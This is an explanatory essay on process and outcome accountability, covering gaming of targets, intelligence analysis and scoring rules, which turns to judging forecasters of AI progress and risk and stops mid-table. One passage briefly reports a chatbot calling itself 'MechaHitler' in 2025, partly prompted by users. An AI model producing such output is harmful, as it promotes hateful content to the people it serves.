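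| | The stock rises | The stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser predicted a rise** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Adviser predicted a fall** | 0 | 1/2 |

Predicting a rise never looks worse than predicting a fall, and sometimes looks much better. An adviser whose analysis points to a fall therefore has a reason to predict a rise anyway. Once every adviser does this, their predictions are right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about which advisers are good.

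Now suppose the client learns only whether the adviser was right. The chance that an adviser is good is 3/5 after a correct prediction and 1/3 after a wrong one, so advisers do best by following their analysis, and are then right 5/8 of the time. Investors in a mutual fund are in a similar position if they see the fund's returns but not its individual trades.

Watching recommendations does harm only when one recommendation makes an expert look much more able than the other. If good advisers in this example could recognize at least 75% of falls, advisers could be honest without hurting their reputations much, and seeing their predictions would help the client better judge who was good.

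Conformity is a greater danger when consequences are hard to observe. Fear of being wrong discourages advisers from giving the answer that sounds impressive, and this fear disappears if nobody will find out whether they were wrong. Prat gives the example of a health reform whose provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to appear. Organizations whose outcomes take a long time to appear have the most reason to rely on process, but they also face the greatest risk of conformity. Prat's model suggests keeping recommendations private until the results are known.

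The model concerns which recommendation an expert makes, though, not the reasoning behind it. A process evaluator who examined only the evidence and methods would not create the same incentive, at least in this model. In practice, few evaluators can read an analysis without learning its conclusion. They may be able to limit the problem by hiding their own opinion of the right answer, which is also one of the conditions under which accountability encourages self-critical thinking.

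Prat offers little evidence that real experts behave this way. He cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds earned lower returns than mutual funds, although pension managers had to explain their strategies to professional clients. The researchers suggested close monitoring as one of several possible explanations.

Judging experts only by consequences can also make their advice worse. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows this for cases where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 10% chance of failing. Declaring it safe will prove correct nine times out of ten, so an engineer who wants a good record will do so, even though the people living below the dam would rather pay for repairs than accept that risk. An evaluator who counts how often experts are right may therefore encourage them to ignore the danger of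 rare disasters.

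## What goes wrong when organizations enforce process rules or outcome targets?

Employees held accountable for following rules may stick to a rule that no longer works, or produce the required paperwork without doing the thinking behind it. If they are judged on targets instead, they may abandon a good method or raise the measured number without improving anything else. Even so, surveys find that organizations with more rules and more targets tend to perform better, though the reason is unclear.

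### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Most experiments hid the evaluator's standards from process-accountable people, whereas employees usually know theirs. In their 2014 handbook chapter, Patil and colleagues point out that outcome-accountable participants often did know their standard, such as the predictions of a statistical model or the judgments of experts. The experiments therefore compared an open-ended request to explain one's reasoning with a specific target, which differs from a company's choice between a rulebook and a sales target.

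Employees can protect themselves from blame by following the approved procedure, even when it leads to a worse decision. Suppose a bank's manual requires three years of accounts, and an online shop with excellent sales applies for a loan with only one. The loan officer can justify a rejection by citing the manual but would have to explain any default after an approval, so the officer may turn down a loan that would probably make money. New employees learn such procedures as the normal way of doing things, so a procedure can outlast the conditions that made it useful.

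Employees can also know what their superiors want without a manual. In an advertising agency, account managers and researchers tend to favor the quantitative analysis their supervisors like, while creative staff favor empathy and personal judgment. According to *Do the Right Thing*, asking both groups to justify their decisions can make each favor its own way of deciding, which may make it harder for them to agree.

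### When following the rules is a mistake

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, gave participants a prescribed rule for making predictions from several cues in a task where chance also played a part. Process accountability encouraged participants to follow the rule too closely, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far from it. The researchers conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend partly on how well the prescribed rule works and how much of the result is unpredictable.

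In the earlier example, a rule was right 70% of the time and someone who departed from it was right 58% of the time. To compare the two errors, suppose this is a hiring rule and the job changes, so that the rule's accuracy falls to 55% and an employee who experiments reaches 65%.

| | The rule still works | The rule is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee always follows the rule** | 70% | 55% |
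| **Employee experiments** | 58% | 65% |

With these numbers, employees should follow the rule if the chance that it still works is above about 45%. If the chance is 80%, following it gives an average accuracy of 67%, compared with 59% for experimenting. A company with a good manual is therefore right to want some conformity. But if its evaluators never look at results, they will not notice when the rule's accuracy drops from 70% to 55%. Outcome accountability makes the drop visible, but it also encourages people to tinker with rules they cannot improve.

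### Blame and procedure in US intelligence

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics blamed US intelligence agencies for failing to connect evidence of the plot. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq, critics blamed the agencies for making too many connections. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this swing "accountability ping-pong" and argue that it mostly changes which errors an agency makes, without reducing their number.

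To see why, suppose an agency examines 200 suspected weapons programs, of which 100 are real. The evidence is usually stronger for the real ones, but the two groups overlap. The agency can reduce its errors by getting better at telling them apart, but that is difficult. It can easily change how much evidence it requires before issuing a warning. The table assumes that evidence strength follows a bell curve in each group, with the averages one standard deviation apart, or one and a half with better analysis.

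| | Real programs reported (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **After blame for a false alarm** | 50 | 16 |
| **After blame for a missed threat** | 84 | 50 |
| **Equally cautious, with better analysis** | 69 | 16 |
| **Equally alert, with better analysis** | 84 | 31 |

After being blamed for missing a threat, the agency reports 84 real programs instead of 50, but it also raises more false alarms, so it still makes 66 errors in total. Better analysis cuts the total to 47, whether the agency most wants to avoid misses or false alarms. Nobody knows how much real agencies could improve, and Tetlock and Mellers describe their diagram of the possible gain as speculative.

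The politicians' blame was a crude form of outcome accountability, based on a few disasters and distorted by hindsight. But the main response within the agencies was procedural. The government set up the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which in 2007 issued the standards on sources, assumptions and alternative explanations described earlier. According to a summary in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), working analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being accurate, on the assumption that the procedures lead to accuracy.

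The 2007 standards ask for accurate judgments, but an evaluator can't score a judgment that is too vague to be wrong. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a report saying that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats, though a new leadership raises the "possibility" of a sharp change in either direction. The report would seem correct whether or not the country changed. One reader could also take "quite possible" to mean a 10% chance and another a 70% chance. If the event happens, a 10% forecast has a Brier score of 1.62 and a 70% forecast has a much better 0.18.

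Vague language protects analysts from unfair blame, but it can also look like compliance with a rule about expressing uncertainty. This is a form of cosmetic compliance, producing the visible signs of a required process without the thinking it was meant to ensure. For example, an analyst who is sure that a government will survive, but whose standards call for alternative explanations, might add a paragraph on a possible coup, give no probability, and leave the conclusion unchanged. A supervisor can see the paragraph but can't tell whether the analyst looked for evidence of a coup.

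Tetlock and Mellers complain that nobody had checked whether the standards worked, but they don't show that the standards failed. The agencies had perhaps the world's largest collection of supervisors' ratings of how analysts reason, and could have compared these ratings with the accuracy of the analysts' later judgments. The comparison might have been embarrassing, because supervisors may give high ratings to analysts who agree with them. The agencies also taught all trainees structured techniques for avoiding bias, but as of 2011, Tetlock and Mellers found no evidence that these techniques had the benefits the courses assumed.

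Agency officials argued against scoring accuracy because numbers would suggest more rigor than the analysts intended, but an analyst who is very unsure can give a wide range. Officials also argued that probabilities don't apply to unique events such as the fall of the Soviet Union. One surprise cannot prove a 10% forecast wrong, but over hundreds of forecasts, an evaluator can check whether events that analysts call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Later forecasting tournaments showed that this is practical, at least for questions with clear answers.

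Other problems with accuracy scores are harder to solve. Tetlock and Mellers list several in their chapter on accountability systems. If an analyst's warning leads police to stop an attack, the warning may count as a false alarm. A forecast may also depend on a policy that the government never adopts. Someone who predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within five years was right, but it is unclear how to score a rival's less precise forecast of ten years. Some analysts also defend an inflated forecast as the right mistake because underestimating an enemy would have been worse.

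This last defense confuses a judgment about probability with a judgment about values. An analyst can report a 10% chance that a country has a weapon, and elected officials can decide whether 10% is enough to act on. Tetlock and Mellers recommend this division of labor, partly because it would make analysts who exaggerate threats easier to identify. They also recognize that politicians might resist it, since few would want to state publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one attack on a city.

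### How people hit a target without improving

A school judged on test scores can raise them without teaching anyone more. This weakens the usual argument for using scores, which is that they show whether pupils have learned, while lesson plans and classroom observations are easy to dress up. In a hypothetical school, 100 pupils take a 50-question test with a pass mark of 30. The target is for 70 to pass, but 64 do, and another six score 28. If someone corrects two wrong answers on each of those six papers, the school hits its target. This changes only 12 of the 5,000 answers and raises the average score by about an eighth of a question.

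The school could get the same result without cheating by tutoring those six pupils and neglecting both the weakest pupils and those sure to pass. This follows from the theory of rewarding what is measured, since teachers spend their time where it will improve the measured result. A target based on the average score would remove the special incentive to focus on pupils near the pass mark, but it would not stop anyone from changing answers. An outside examiner could make cheating harder but would not stop teachers from neglecting subjects that the test leaves out.

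Business managers have also manipulated results to meet targets. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at H. J. Heinz, the food company, received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers changed the timing of shipments to customers and paid for services before receiving them. These moves produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money.

Forecasters can also improve their scores by adding easy questions, such as whether a summer day in Phoenix, Arizona, will be dry. If a team averages a Brier score of 0.40 on 20 hard questions and then adds 20 easy ones on which it averages 0.02, its overall average improves to 0.21, although the team is no better at forecasting. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the questions or by comparing teams on the same ones.

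These examples show that gaming is possible, but not that it usually outweighs the benefits of targets. *Toward a Culture of Consequences* (2010), a report by the research organization RAND, reviewed nine systems that attach incentives to measured performance in child care, education, health care, emergency preparedness and transportation. It found that such systems change how providers behave, and that some evidence links them to better long-term outcomes. Unintended consequences varied by sector, and few of the systems had been evaluated well enough to show whether they were worth their cost.

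### Distrust and the choice of system

Managers often choose between process and outcome accountability without good evidence about which works better. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found in *Accountability and Ideology* that political views influence the choice when such evidence is lacking. In the first of their two studies, according to the website Big Think, 75 business students and executives placed themselves on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. They then considered three organizations: an unspecified company, a school board evaluating teachers, and a large company trying to prevent racial discrimination in hiring.

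Conservatives leaned toward outcome accountability for the unspecified company and liberals toward process accountability, and the split was wider for teachers. The preferences reversed on hiring, where liberals wanted to compare the company's share of Black employees with the national share and conservatives preferred training and monitoring of decisions. One liberal participant wanted outcome measures for hiring because they thought people pay lip service to diversity. Another wanted process measures for teachers because they thought teachers are professionals who know best how to evaluate their colleagues.

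Patil and colleagues report that support for outcome accountability was correlated with suspicion of the people being judged. Managers often assume that results are harder to fake than procedures, so they use outcome accountability for people they think might cheat. The cases of the Heinz managers and the altered test papers are reasons to doubt this assumption.

Participants also interpreted cheating in ways that protected their opinions. When they learned that teachers had found ways to adjust test scores, liberals tended to blame the scoring system and wanted to switch to process accountability. Conservatives tended to see the cheating as further proof that schools needed stricter outcome accountability. When personnel managers manipulated hiring numbers, the two sides again swapped arguments.

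Both dishonest staff and an impossible target can lead to cheating, so cheating alone doesn't show which is at fault. A school board could learn more from the pattern of cheating. Cheating concentrated among a few teachers would suggest a problem with those teachers, while cheating that rises everywhere when the target becomes harder to reach would suggest a problem with the target.

In the second study by Tetlock and colleagues, managers with different politics did agree when they had clear evidence about whether employees were trustworthy and how closely effort was tied to success. Asking people about their politics at the start of the first study may have made them answer more politically. The participants were also choosing systems for imaginary organizations, and managers who have to live with the results may be more careful.

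Distrust may be a reason to use process accountability. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, studied people who invest other people's money and can profit from risks that others bear, a situation economists call moral hazard. Suppose a fund manager receives 10% of any gain and pays nothing toward losses. If an investment is equally likely to gain $100,000 or lose $150,000, then on average the clients lose $30,000, after the manager's share of any gain, and the manager earns $5,000.

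Across three studies with different tasks and participants, Pitesa and Thau found that power made people more likely to serve themselves in such situations, but only when they lacked suitable accountability. Holding them accountable for their decision procedure reduced self-serving choices and weakened the effect of power. This is probably because the fund manager would struggle to explain why this investment was good for the clients, whereas a lucky gain would need no explanation. The finding may not extend to a manager who has months to prepare documents that make the decision look sound, and it doesn't rule out solving the problem with a better outcome contract. If the manager also paid 10% of losses, the same investment would cost them $2,500 on average.

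### Do rules and targets work better together?

Cases of failure are weak evidence of how often organizations benefit from rules and targets. In *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018) provide the broadest evidence on this question, combining 120 samples from 108 studies. They distinguish three kinds of control. Outcome control sets goals and rewards people for reaching them. Behavior control prescribes procedures and evaluates whether people follow them, so it resembles strict process accountability. Clan control relies on shared norms, which managers encourage through selection, training and social contact.

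| Control | Average correlation with performance | Likely range across settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | 0.24 | −0.22 to 0.61 |
| **Behavior** | 0.26 | −0.12 to 0.58 |
| **Clan** | 0.32 | −0.14 to 0.68 |

Outcome, behavior and clan control are all associated with better performance on average. Outcome and behavior control differ negligibly, each accounting for about 6% or 7% of the variation in performance, while clan control accounts for about 10%. These averages are consistent with the failures described above, because the wide ranges include settings where more control is associated with worse performance.

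Behavior control had a stronger link with performance in sales (0.29) and information systems development (0.30) than in new product development (0.11) or human resource management (0.12). This fits the idea that rules help most when the work follows known steps. When Sihag and Rijsdijk accounted for all three controls, behavior control also had a stronger link with flexibility, innovation and learning (0.16) than outcome control did (0.04). That is hard to reconcile with Patil and colleagues' expectation that outcome accountability encourages innovation. Sihag and Rijsdijk suggest that managers who prescribe procedures also stay more involved in the work.

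These correlations don't establish that controls improve performance, because competent managers may both set clear rules and run successful teams for other reasons. Studies that followed organizations over time found similar correlations, which makes it less likely that success leads to more controls but doesn't rule out competent management as the explanation. About nine in ten samples also relied on people's own reports of performance, and a manager who is proud of a team may give generous answers about both its procedures and its results. In the seven samples that measured performance from records, the correlation between outcome control and performance was only 0.14, and the margin of error included zero. Sihag and Rijsdijk found no significant difference between the two kinds of data, but they could easily have missed one because so few samples were based on records.

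Sihag and Rijsdijk also conclude that the controls are complements, meaning that each makes the others more effective. Their method can't establish this. A direct test would check whether rules improve performance more in organizations that also have targets, but very few of the studies reported the necessary figures. Sihag and Rijsdijk instead estimated each control's direct link with performance and added its indirect links through the other two. For outcome control, this raised the estimate from 0.10 to 0.23, which they took as evidence that the controls strengthen one another.

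The figure rises whenever organizations that use one control tend to use the others and all the controls are positively linked to performance. Suppose companies score 50 for performance with neither rules nor targets, 60 with either one alone, and 62 with both. Rules and targets are then substitutes, because the second adds only 2 points instead of 10. Now suppose 40 companies have both, 40 have neither, and 10 have each one alone. The method would estimate a direct effect of 6 points and a total effect of 9.6 for each control, and so would wrongly classify them as complements.

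Better evidence on combinations has to come from experiments, and there are few. In the forecasting tournament, people in the hybrid condition were about as accurate as those judged only on outcomes. Patil and colleagues warn that hybrids can also combine the faults of both systems. They cite research on teams whose members received both individual and group rewards. Members often responded to the conflict by focusing on one goal and neglecting the other, and performance suffered. A hybrid of rules and targets could have the same effect if employees can't satisfy both, as when a call center requires a long script but limits the length of calls.

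A group's norms may offset the errors that its accountability system encourages. In two further experiments, Patil and colleagues found that self-focused norms reduced excessive conformity under process accountability, while norms that focused on others reduced excessive deviation under outcome accountability. *Systemic incongruity*, Patil's 2014 dissertation, reports two laboratory experiments with the same pattern, though these may be the same experiments. In its field study, working supervisors preferred either employees who conformed or employees who deviated when the norms and the accountability system pushed in the same direction, but had no clear preference when the two pushed in opposite directions. A bank with strict lending rules might therefore benefit from a culture in which officers speak up for their own judgment, but nobody seems to have tested whether creating one would improve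 its loans.

Patil and colleagues propose that managers explain whom a procedure is meant to help and give employees a fair hearing when they depart from it. The loan officer could then approve the online shop's loan and defend the decision on its merits. This remedy for blind conformity is plausible and takes little effort, but it is based on research about fairness and motivation rather than tests of accountability systems.

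An organization can use outcomes to evaluate its rules as well as its people. Tetlock and Mellers wanted intelligence agencies to test their supervisors' ratings this way. If ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.27, as comment ratings did in the tournament, an agency would need scored forecasts from about 105 analysts for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If highly rated analysts proved no more accurate than others, the agency would have reason to change its standards or the way supervisors apply them. It could also randomly assign some trainees to learn the structured techniques and compare their later accuracy with that of the other trainees. Both tests require enough forecasts with clear answers, which are easier to collect on elections and troop movements than on once-in-a-generation events.

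## How should people who forecast AI progress and AI risk be judged?

Many forecasts about AI resolve within months, and evaluators can score these much as researchers did in the ten-month tournament, where outcome accountability produced the better forecasts. Evaluators can't do this with forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, so they have to rely on the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner, on agreement with other forecasters, or on the quality of the written reasoning. None of these has a proven link with accuracy about the distant future.

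### Why late outcomes are hard to reward

Scoring forecasters on outcomes can work despite delay. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) notes that a good scoring rule still works if the evaluator will probably never check the answer. Even a small chance of being scored is a reason to be honest. But forecasters must expect to collect the reward. Suppose a company asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt this quarter, and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The employee does best to answer zero, because a bankrupt company won't pay.

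Outcome scores are biased for forecasts of human extinction, because evaluators can compute them only if humanity survives. If anyone is alive in 2100 to score forecasts of extinction by that year, a forecaster who gave it a 0% chance will have a perfect score, and one who gave it 10% will have a worse score, whichever estimate was more reasonable.

Forecasts with distant deadlines can resolve early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

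Evaluators should be careful with such early results, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. For example, if four of ten possible milestones will occur by 2040, a cautious forecaster who gives each one a 40% chance will have a better average Brier score than a bold forecaster who gives each one 80% (0.48 against 0.80, where lower is better). But if two milestones have occurred by 2026 and an evaluator scores only those, the bold forecaster has the better score, 0.08 against 0.72. Evaluators therefore need questions with early deadlines to produce a fair early score.

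### What the scores show so far

The Forecasting Research Institute collected such questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

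| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| **MATH (competition mathematics)** | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **MMLU (questions on many academic subjects)** | 7.2% | 25% |
| **QuALITY (understanding long texts)** | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts had given each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Together, the four results are probably not much stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI than a single result would be, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply, and the evidence would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

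Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which expecting little change usually works, but the same habit leads to bad forecasts of AI. Participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

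The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy on the early questions gave little reason to prefer anyone's estimate of the danger by 2100. But the test was weak. If only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, and a study of 169 people would usually be too small to detect it. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

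Forecasts made a year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, who predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath (very hard mathematics)** | 40% | 40.7% |
| **RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1)** | 1.1 | 1.13 |
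| **SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software)** | 88% | 80.9% |
| **OSWorld (using a computer)** | 60% | 72.6% |
| **Cybench (hacking competitions)** | 62% | 82% |
| **Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI** | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| **Americans naming technology as the country's top problem** | 2% | 0.625% |

People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree about what benchmarks mean. Two forecasters can both predict 40% on FrontierMath, one because they expect AI to automate research soon and the other because they expect AI to do well on tests long before it can run a laboratory. Both will get the same score for that prediction, so the score can't settle their disagreement.

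The institute's newer panel, which Murphy and colleagues describe, regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts. One question is about the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

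In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, expected the agreement to come in 2050. Experts who saw AI make most of a year's expected progress within three weeks have reason to check whether their long-term forecasts rest on the same assumptions as their short-term ones, though the fast rise in time horizons doesn't prove that 2050 is too late.

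### A scenario graded by its own authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first predictions with events and calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%.

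Publishing such precise predictions and then grading them is unusual and useful. But the February grade depended heavily on how the authors combined the results of 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Averaging by category, so that computing power did not dominate, gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One item also had two possible grades because the published graph of coding ability contained an error. Progress was 66% of the pace in that graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

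Lifland and Kokotajlo give reasonable arguments for these choices, but they made them after seeing the results and were grading themselves. An outcome score can look objective even when the evaluator has this much freedom. A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing the scoring formula along with the forecast and asking someone else to apply it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to interpret predictions that had no numbers. One prediction in the scenario was that there would be no more chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users had encouraged them. When a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, partly in response to users' prompts, they couldn't say whether the incident contradicted the prediction.

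### How far should a track record count?

Some researchers hope to use forecasters' records on questions that resolve soon to decide whom to believe on questions that resolve later. The Forecasting Research Institute writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate about benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. The case for this is that skilled writing can make a bad forecast persuasive without making it accurate. Someone who has repeatedly misjudged AI should have to explain why their next forecast deserves more trust.

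Others think a forecaster's track record is misleading when conditions change. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts don't see any anomaly.

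The failures are a good reason not to judge AI forecasters by their records on elections and wars. Their records on AI itself still matter, but those can mislead too. AI has mostly moved faster than forecasters expected since 2022, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress now has a good record, whether or not they understand what caused the progress. An evaluator can identify the forecasters who do understand by looking at cases where progress was slower than expected. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, "AI 2027" predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best system reached 74.5%. Someone who was right about both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench did more than predict rapid progress every time.

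Forecasters can also be judged on what they learn from their mistakes. Todd, a member of the expert panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He explains that many of his early forecasts were halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one. This mistake was specific enough to correct, and Todd reports that his forecasts improved after he did so.

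### Scoring forecasters against one another

When outcomes are missing, an evaluator can score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead. In proxy scoring, everyone submits a forecast privately, and the evaluator scores each person by how close they came to the average of the other participants' forecasts. This works if the average is more accurate than most individuals, as it usually is. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

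Lehmann describes one direct test of proxy scoring, a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and others on forecasting unlikely events. Forecasts were more accurate under proxy scoring than when people were simply asked for them, and about as accurate as under Brier scoring.

Proxy scoring rewards people for guessing the majority view. Someone who believes a risk is 30%, but expects the others to average 5%, does best to report 5%. Adjustments to the proxy can make this worse. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a recommendation to use an extremized average, which moves the group's forecast away from 50% because each person holds only part of the evidence, making their average too cautious. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. But it also turns a 5% chance of catastrophe into 0.3%, so the method could push forecasters to report that a serious risk is negligible.

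Surrogate scoring, which the same paper describes, tries to correct for the group's mistakes. Suppose past questions suggest that the majority is wrong a fraction e of the time, whichever answer is true. The evaluator scores each forecast as if the majority were right, and then adjusts:

corrected score = [(1 − e) × (score if the majority is right) − e × (score if it is wrong)] / (1 − 2e)

For example, a forecaster might give an event a 75% chance when e is 0.2. If the majority also expects the event, the corrected score is (0.8 × 0.125 − 0.2 × 1.125) / 0.6, or −0.21. If the majority expects the opposite, it is 1.46. When the event happens, the majority will have expected it 80% of the time, so these scores average 0.125, the same Brier score the forecaster would have received from the outcome itself.

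With the right value of e, dissenters lose nothing on average. That value is hard to find because the evaluator has to estimate it from other questions. If the majority is usually right about elections but wrong more than half the time about AI, the corrected scores will favor the people who are wrong about AI.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed a version for groups in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The evaluator recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into independent teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

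A weakness of rewarding forecasters for matching each other is that it encourages careful work only if they all expect it from one another. Suppose three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero, all repeat 100 million from a quick search, or all reach 500 million through careful modeling. Each set of answers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer is stable if Bob and Charlie know that one participant always does the careful work, and if everyone who does it reaches the same answer.

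To test the method, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did, and both did better than no reward. This is encouraging, but as Lehmann points out, participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters, whom the researchers scored on real outcomes. With a question about 2100, researchers would not yet have outcomes against which to score either team.

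In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They largely converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. Agreement alone would be poor evidence of accuracy, since the scoring rule rewards forecasters for agreeing.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each member of the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of five has a 41% chance of finding it and a team of 50 has a 99.5% chance, so a forecaster scored against the larger team can safely use it. Large teams don't help when the problem is a shared assumption. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, an expert scored against the superforecasters would have done best by reporting 2.3%,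 even if the expert believed 50%.

Asking about other people's opinions can also confuse readers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would describe AI progress at the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect 30% of the panel to call it moderate. The report would have given that person's probability of moderate progress as 30% instead of zero. The institute corrected both the report and the announcement, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

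Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for policy or business. Most are so complicated that participants can't see how being honest would benefit them.

### Judging the written reasoning

Evaluators can also assess the reasoning behind a forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgments, including judgments of how insightful an explanation is. It also suggests that outside judges rate explanations for creativity, logical rigor and factual accuracy, partly to discourage laziness under reciprocal scoring.

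The best available estimate of the correlation between such ratings and accuracy is 0.27, from the ten-month tournament, whose questions resolved within a year. Nobody can yet calculate the correlation for forecasts about 2100. Judges can also reward conformity. In 2022, for example, a judge who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype would probably have given a low rating to an explanation of why AI would soon win a gold medal in mathematics.

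Looking for definite mistakes is safer than rating overall quality. Epoch AI found that some forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the highest achievable score. An evaluator could have rejected those forecasts the day they were made. Of the 33 explanations for the revenue forecasts, 22 were too vague to show whether the writer had understood the question. Some, for example, proposed to continue a trend without naming it.

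Reasoning transparency is a process standard that makes such mistakes easier to find. Writers who follow it begin with their main conclusions, identify the considerations that matter most, state how confident they are in each important claim, and explain what supports it, whether that is careful analysis, an expert's opinion or only a hunch. A reader can then find the weakest step without agreeing with the conclusion. Judging forecasters by this standard gives them less reason to conform than judging them by how convincing they are.

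In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that their earlier method has "huge weaknesses". It used time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers, but nobody knows what time horizon that would require. People also disagree strongly about the shape of the trend, and different assumptions about it can give very different dates. The authors therefore added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

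Transparent forecasters are not necessarily accurate. A writer can comply cosmetically by attaching a confidence level to every claim without thinking hard about any of them. The standard mainly helps other people find errors, so it works only if someone competent reads the analysis and the writer responds.

### A forecast revised in November 2026

Three months after that update, the same group sharply shortened its forecasts. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

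The forecasts concern a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They compared several methods.

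| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
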